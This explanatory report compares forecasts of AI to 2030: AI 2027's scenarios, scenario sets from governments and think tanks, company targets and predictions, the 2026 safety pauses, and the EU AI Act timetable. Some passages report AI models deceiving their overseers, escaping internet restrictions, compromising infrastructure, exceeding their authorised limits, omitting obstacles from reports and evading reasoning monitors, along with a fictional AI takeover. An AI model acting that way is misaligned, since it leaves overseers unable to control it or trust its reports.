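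*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their competing AIs with a shared one, but the AIs have arranged the deal for their own benefit. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

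In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in text people can read. It still reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. A treaty with China follows in July. By 2029 poverty is disappearing, but a very small group controls the AI.

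In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. If they do, he expects most of the economy to be automated by about 2029. The team kept the 2027 date partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

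*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure the two later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues were worried enough to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the agreement they have in mind as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. That is much slower than the story's slowdown ending, which the group never recommended.

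### An earlier prediction of a government AGI project

Several of these ideas were already in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. More computing power and better algorithms were each giving roughly a threefold gain a year, or about tenfold together, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that work on their own. On that basis, he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies of such an AI might then make ten years of algorithmic progress in one.

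Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave it to a private company once they understood its military importance. He thought this could happen without formal nationalisation, with AI companies working for the government much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, or forming a joint venture with it.

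Nobody can check the prediction until the end of 2028. *AI 2027* contains a milder version of it, with a joint committee in October 2027, but this agreement is weak evidence because Kokotajlo also worked at OpenAI until 2024, and both he and Aschenbrenner assumed that the White House would come to treat AI mainly as a security matter. So far it has put more weight on growth. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report from the UK Government Office for Science, describes American policy as having moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach. Something alarming would probably have to happen before a government takeover, as it does in both works.

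### The slow view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. They argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet and will change the economy a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They don't present this as a dated story.

They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people work, which must happen before the products are worth much. New methods may come quickly, but reliable products take longer, and reorganising work takes longest. Their best-known example is the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity and trained workers to use them,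 which took about forty years.

The risk of harm slows adoption further. A bad email draft does little harm, but a hospital or an airline can't let AI learn by making mistakes, and regulators in those fields demand evidence before they approve anything. People can also adopt AI quickly but use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

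The LEAP panel's forecast that 18% of working hours will involve AI by 2030 is well above that, and implies much faster adoption than electricity had. More than four-fifths of working hours would still not involve AI, which is far closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to an economy mostly automated by 2029. The share of working hours that involve AI is therefore one of the better measures for judging which side is right.

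The slow view also leads to different advice on regulation. If AI's effects spread over decades, governments have time to respond to problems as they appear, and existing regulators can apply current rules to AI in medicine, aviation or finance. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help however AI develops, such as AI accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands by licensing developers or banning open models, because everyone relying on the same few systems would share their weaknesses. They also think some laws should make AI easier to adopt, as an American law of 2000 did for electronic signatures by giving them legal force.

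Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about decades can't be proved wrong by 2029, but they also made some more specific predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. If this is right, that prediction looks doubtful.

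The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It pointed out that doctors, lawyers and other professionals had started using chatbots very quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to adapt. It saw no reason for AI to stop improving near human level, and doubted that monitoring and restrictions would be enough to control an AI that had its own goals and was much cleverer than its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in such controls, which engineers already use for other dangerous systems.

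The reply's strongest argument is that slow adoption would delay most of AI's benefits without delaying superintelligence if AI develops as it does in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI improves itself inside one company, without hospitals or factories having to change how they work first. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could reach superintelligence alone, because much useful knowledge comes only from experience in the outside world. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research inside a company, but it doesn't establish whether a company could reach superintelligence without that outside experience.

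Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in November 2025. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, that an AI able to do almost everything people can would not be normal if it came soon, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. They still disagree mainly about whether such an AI can arrive within a few years.

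### Sets from governments and think tanks

Officials tend to publish sets of scenarios, perhaps because a single one would look like a prediction. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four trajectories. GO-Science followed with five scenarios in June. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, also has five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes a shorter outlook to 2030.

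| Set | Axes | AI in 2030, from slowest to fastest | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Speed of progress | About the level of late 2025; well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days; many professional tasks that take a month; equal to or better than people at cognitive work | Not used to separate the trajectories |
| GO-Science (UK) | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks; matches most people at most of them; beats experts at virtually all | No UK intervention, but other countries can act |
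| CFG | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several | From useful but narrow tools to fully autonomous general agents | Differs from story to story |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Speed of progress | Anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration | Recommends no particular policy |

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, extended trends and consulted experts. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on each of nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects, so AI can advance further in some abilities than in others within a trajectory. One example is "Digital Only AI", a variant of continued progress. The experts agreed that current evidence couldn't rule out any of the four trajectories, and they had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace, so the paper gives no probabilities.

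The paper's evidence stops in October 2025, and some of it is already out of date. In its slowest trajectory, AI stays roughly as capable as it was then, but AI has already improved well beyond that level. Progress could still stall, though at a higher level than the paper describes.

"Progress Continues", in which AI completes month-long tasks, may also be too slow. The paper illustrates its trajectories with the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. METR measured this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes in spring 2026, so reaching 160 hours, or a working month, takes 5.7 doublings. AI would get there in about spring 2029 on METR's slower trend, which doubles every 196 days, and in about spring 2028 on its faster trend, which doubles every 122 days. Professional work is messier than software tests, so this doesn't show that AI will do a month of ordinary office work by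 then. But a government that treats "Progress Continues" as its middle case for 2030 is planning around the slower trend.

GO-Science built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The experts chose the five that seemed most diverse and informative, not necessarily the most likely. The 2026 set follows broadly the same method, so AI taking off in one scenario out of five doesn't mean the team sees a 20% chance of it.

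The new set treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty instead of a part of adoption, and its evidence is entirely new. GO-Science also seems surer that AI will matter. The slowest scenario of 2023 was called "AI Disappoints". In 2026 GO-Science expects AI to keep improving, and according to the foreword it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030. The new set has no equivalent of the stall in the OECD paper, although the two were published only four months apart.

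The British scenarios are most useful where they put the same AI into two different societies. AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm, while in "Open Frontier", AI is widely available, many more jobs disappear and defenders struggle. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most work in "Augmented Growth" and the economy booms, while in "Transformation Economy" they don't, and most of the profits go abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the effects of AI depend heavily on how people adopt it.

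GO-Science leaves British policy out of its five scenarios so that officials can add a policy to each one and ask what it would change. The scenarios still include policy made outside Britain. In "Augmented Growth", the most comfortable of the five, international standards keep most AI systems secure, so the scenario already assumes a good deal of successful regulation.

CFG's five scenarios are dated stories about fictional companies, and each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. One company then makes a last attempt with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people regard AI as an ordinary tool.

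In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt works. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and in December 2027 outsiders remove its safeguards. Automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. During 2028 the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws against openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the laws can't remove the models already online. Governments in *AI 2027* also act after the damage, but they don't pass laws.

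"Plateau" has turned out wrong about 2026. Spending on AI and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have both kept rising. An AI winter could still begin in 2027, but it would have to start differently from the one in "Plateau".

Much like the OECD paper, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says progress to 2030 could level off, continue or speed up sharply. It expected that, if recent trends held, AI would by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take a person several days. Starting from METR's spring measurement, AI would reach tasks of three working days around the end of 2027, even if task length doubled every 196 days.

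The official documents are not fully independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input, and Bengio was also one of their experts. GO-Science cites the safety report and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, and a member of the institute's staff advised the OECD team.

### Testing a story and testing a set

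A detailed story is easy to check and very unlikely to come true as a whole. Suppose a reader finds *AI 2027* broadly convincing and gives each of these steps a chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over a leading company's coding in 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| China steals the company's best model | 40% | 20% |
| The US government joins the company's management | 30% | 6% |
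| The company finds signs that its newest model is working against it | 40% | 2.4% |
| The managers keep using the model | 50% | 1.2% |

The reader accepts the general idea but should give this version only a 1.2% chance. Without the theft, and with the other figures unchanged, the chance is 3%. The danger itself has a higher probability than either figure, because a company could keep using a treacherous model without any theft or government committee. Anyone estimating the risk of an AI takeover has to add up the probabilities of all the routes to it. Readers can go wrong by believing the general claim because the details are vivid, or by dismissing it because a few details turn out false.

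Those details do let outsiders check the story against events as they happen. For example, it has the stock market rising 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington late that year. Neither prediction matters much to the argument, but checking many of them together shows whether the story rests on a good understanding of how events are moving.

A widely read scenario can also affect what happens. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. If it prompts officials to protect AI models from theft earlier, the scenario will become less accurate for a good reason, and anyone grading it will have trouble distinguishing that from a forecasting mistake.

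The OECD scenarios range from no progress to AI that surpasses people, so almost any outcome fits one of them and nobody can show that the set as a whole is wrong. GO-Science says that the real future will include elements of every scenario, which makes its set nearly as hard to disprove. Individual claims that accompany the scenarios can still prove wrong, such as the British expectation that AI will have a profound impact by 2030.

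Officials can use a set of scenarios without probabilities to find plans that would go badly wrong in some future, but not to decide how much to spend. A hypothetical £1 billion retraining programme might save £8 billion if job losses were as widespread as in "Transformation Economy" or "Take-Off", and nothing otherwise. On average, it would save more than it cost only if the chance of such losses were above 12.5%. GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, so a minister deciding on the programme would need an estimate of that chance from another source.

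## The AI companies' own targets and predictions

The leading AI companies use and test models months before the public sees them, so their statements about coming systems may rest on evidence that scenario writers and other outsiders don't have. But the companies also use those statements to raise money, and they usually decide for themselves whether they have met a target.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

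In October 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman announced them on a livestream, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the automated researcher as AI that can handle entire research projects on its own.

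OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had its AI intern. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defined the intern as AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The AI researcher would also work under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) reports that it could set its own research questions.

This target is less ambitious than the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The forecasters expect that in 2027 AI will be able to take over research from the best people, while OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that works under supervision some months later. Meeting OpenAI's target on time therefore wouldn't show that the forecasters were right.

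OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Between January and July 2026, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's 18 November follow-up gives success rates for agents working without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

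If agents working alone usually fail at a day's work, they presumably do no better on work that takes several days. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible only if "under human direction" allows for frequent help, or if "well-defined" excludes many of its researchers' tasks. OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the target comfortably or barely.

Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give them.

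The trend gives a rough idea of what agents might do by the 2028 deadline. On the longer tasks, their odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds keep rising at that rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks alone by March 2028. That would make them dependable for a day's work, but the target requires AI to run whole projects and choose what to study, and these figures don't measure either ability.

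People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that when researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them. Two months later, staff who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

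How long agents run is a poor guide to how much they contribute. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science, and that the company's computing power grew at the same time.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the twelvefold gain Anthropic's employees reported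 in informal polls. The companies use different models, but how they asked the question probably explains much of the difference.

### The "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold for that rating, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. Astra was the first model meeting that threshold that OpenAI had released outside the company.

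The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires a model that can do AI research without people. A High rating therefore supports OpenAI's claim to have an AI research intern, but it doesn't show that the company is close to having an automated researcher.

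OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to make a similar comparison. Infobae reports that 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The result is lopsided enough to be meaningful despite the small sample, but it shows only which help the researchers prefer, not how much faster they work with it.

The tests behind the rating cover narrower skills. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi, lists five, including finding out why a research experiment failed, speeding up a calculation on an OpenAI chip and improving an already trained model. In another, the AI has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model. Astra cut that time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, according to *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist. This made training about 1.75 times as fast with Astra and 1.17 times as fast with Sol.

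Large training runs may improve much less, because an idea that works on a small model can fail on a big one. Zvi thinks there are too few tests to give a good picture by themselves, but that they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. He also notes that Astra and Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though only Astra is rated High.

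That index shows little of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. Zvi suggests that Anthropic's faster growth may partly reflect catching up with OpenAI, which used to lead on the index.

### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", something close to AGI, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, be able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does, and work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.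 Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

To make the prediction testable, Redwood Research worked out what such a system could automate:

- AI research and development, with little or no human help
- scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

Redwood will count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI is obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027. Redwood also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to work out what Anthropic should expect to see before then.

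| Date | What AI should be doing inside the company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as fast and usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Makes them about 5 times as fast and usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
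| February 2027 | Does all or nearly all AI research |

By December 2026, most of the evidence suggested that Anthropic was well behind this timetable. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. But if its agents are similar to OpenAI's, they usually can't complete a day's work on their own, let alone many months of it.

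Some results fit the timetable better. Redwood thought AI on this path would be able to build huge but easily checked programs from scratch by October or November, and the prototype operating system from Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly that kind of project. Redwood had also extended the trend in METR's tests to predict time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached both in the spring.

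Anthropic's prediction will probably prove wrong, though it could still come true. AI that can take over AI research would pass the first of Redwood's tests, and the AI Futures Project's most aggressive method gives February 2027 as the date for such AI. Most of the project's other methods give dates after Redwood's deadline.

If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the time Anthropic predicted, that would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. Redwood takes Anthropic's "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%, and puts the probability at 6% itself. On those figures, Redwood would have given the outcome 1.9 times the probability Anthropic did (94% against 50%). If powerful AI does arrive in time, Anthropic will have given that outcome more than eight times the probability Redwood did.

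Anthropic's later statements are more cautious. In June 2026, it said in *When AI builds itself* that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend held. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubles every four months, it reaches two working weeks in January 2027 and a working month in May. At 80% success, AI would reach two working weeks around autumn 2027. The June statement is therefore close to a simple extension of METR's trend. The Random Archivist reports that Anthropic now calls it "plausible" in its safety planning that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, which is a much weaker claim than expecting it.

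Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has instead moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement earlier. According to The Random Archivist, he had thought 2028 the more likely year but switched to 2027 in October, after new results on AI's research judgement. TasteVal, a test of that judgement, gives two very different rates of improvement. Measured by experimental computing, performance had recently doubled about every three months, but the quality of the final result on a fixed budget doubled only every 14.6 months. Over 14.6 months, the faster rate gives nearly a thirtyfold improvement and the slower one a doubling, so the case for 2027 depends heavily on which measure matters more in real research.

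### Google's remarks and the money at stake

Google's leaders have neither defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) nor given a date for it. The Random Archivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. Readers can't check that forecast without knowing how Google measures acceleration.

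OpenAI similarly said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These remarks from rival companies make it more believable that AI is helping to build its successors, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps, since each company would look bad if it alone reported no progress.

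All of these companies have money at stake. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Zvi mentions, within weeks of METR's report and the release of Claude Fable 5.2. A financial motive doesn't make a prediction false, but published results that could hurt the company, such as the low coding success rates OpenAI reported for its own systems, deserve more trust than announcements of success.

OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI shows how much freedom a company has when it judges its own progress. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model that created AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Sam Altman had reportedly called the term "very poorly defined" days earlier. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored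 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles, but only 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organisers use to compare companies. The organisers also said that mastering their test doesn't prove a system is AGI.

### Plans for computing power

OpenAI announced its best-known spending figure, $1.4 trillion for computing, along with its research targets. Altman later said this covered about eight years, so it runs past 2030. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, less than half of what anyone who had read the $1.4 trillion as a plan for 2030 would have expected. Both figures could be right if OpenAI meant to spend the other $800 billion from 2031 to 2033.

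After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. The companies' figures for 2030 are better evidence of their ambitions than of what they will build, because even plans for the current year can change this much within months.

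### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on safety grounds in 2026, which none of the companies' dated targets had allowed for. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports.

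On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's figures, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply the total dropped by only about 2%. A rule that restricts one model may therefore do little to slow a company unless it also covers what the company does with the spare chips.

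Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. METR still estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been almost twice as fast as before, but a partial pause of a few weeks would barely affect a measure that covers a whole year.

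The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, and that by the 25th the company had announced another pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

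OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, only seven weeks after that report. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as cheaper and more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and limited access to the model's less restricted settings. But according to the system card, as Zvi quotes it, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

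Stops of this length would not delay the 2028 target by much. If OpenAI had to stop for two weeks in every quarter from December 2026 and made no progress during those weeks, an automated researcher otherwise due in March 2028 would arrive in about June. The real delay would probably be shorter, because OpenAI's researchers kept using most of their chips in August.

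## AI laws already scheduled to take effect by 2030

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were voluntary, and each company could end its own at any time. A deadline set by law is firmer because it binds every company the law covers until legislators amend it. But a legal duty can apply for a year before anyone has the power to enforce it.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, with the last main stage on 2 August 2028 according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer an AI system or model in the EU, or whose system produces output that people in the EU use.

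The Act's bans took effect first. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices prohibited since February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A ninth ban, which started on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

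A company can break the new ban without meaning to. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban also covers general image and video tools if the prohibited output is foreseeable and repeatable and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it. On the same date, companies whose generative AI was already on sale before August 2026 had to start marking its output in a way software can detect. Newer systems have had to do this from launch.

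The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Providers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can decide that a model trained with less compute also poses systemic risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

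Companies that make "high-risk" AI systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, exams, policing and border control. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

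Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even after the duties begin in December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could start using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and still use it in 2029 without having to comply, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, and older AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases must comply by the end of 2030. The number of systems that comply will probably rise slowly for years.

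### Why the high-risk dates moved

The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were originally due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 months. It also delayed the duties for products, originally due a year later, by 12 months. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then, companies had to prepare for the August date in case the amendment failed.

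The official reason was that technical standards weren't ready and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. European standards bodies are writing these standards to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones, and a company that follows them can presume it complies.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission had proposed ten packages to simplify EU laws by 2026, after EU leaders called for this. The AI amendments were part of that programme.

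The companies got a shorter delay than they wanted, and none for general-purpose models. The lack of a delay for those models fits the official explanation, since their duties didn't depend on the missing standards. But late standards don't explain the amendment's exemptions for medium-sized companies, such as simpler technical documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes these exemptions as part of the Commission's wider drive for competitiveness.

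The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for some systems. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, which is sensible because the fixed dates apply even if the standards are late again. Forecasters should be less sure that the dates will hold, because legislators could pass another delay, and companies will have the same argument for one if the standards are still missing in mid-2027.

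### Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission couldn't fine them for breaching them. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

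The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the gap is large, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that dozens of models will soon exceed the legal thresholds.

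The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

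So far, enforcement has consisted of questions. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders, urging the Commission to follow up by testing models and, if necessary, fining companies or removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much computing power they use. A company that understated its training compute might avoid the 10²⁵ FLOP rules for some time before anyone noticed.

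The Act also leaves a gap for models that companies use only internally. It generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A company that used its best model only to speed up its own research could argue that it had few obligations to the Commission for that model. If METR is right that unreleased AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic, this gap affects the systems that matter most to the forecasts for 2027.

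### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether the list of high-risk areas needs new headings. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must review the whole Act, including how enforcement works and whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. A further report on enforcement is due in August 2031.

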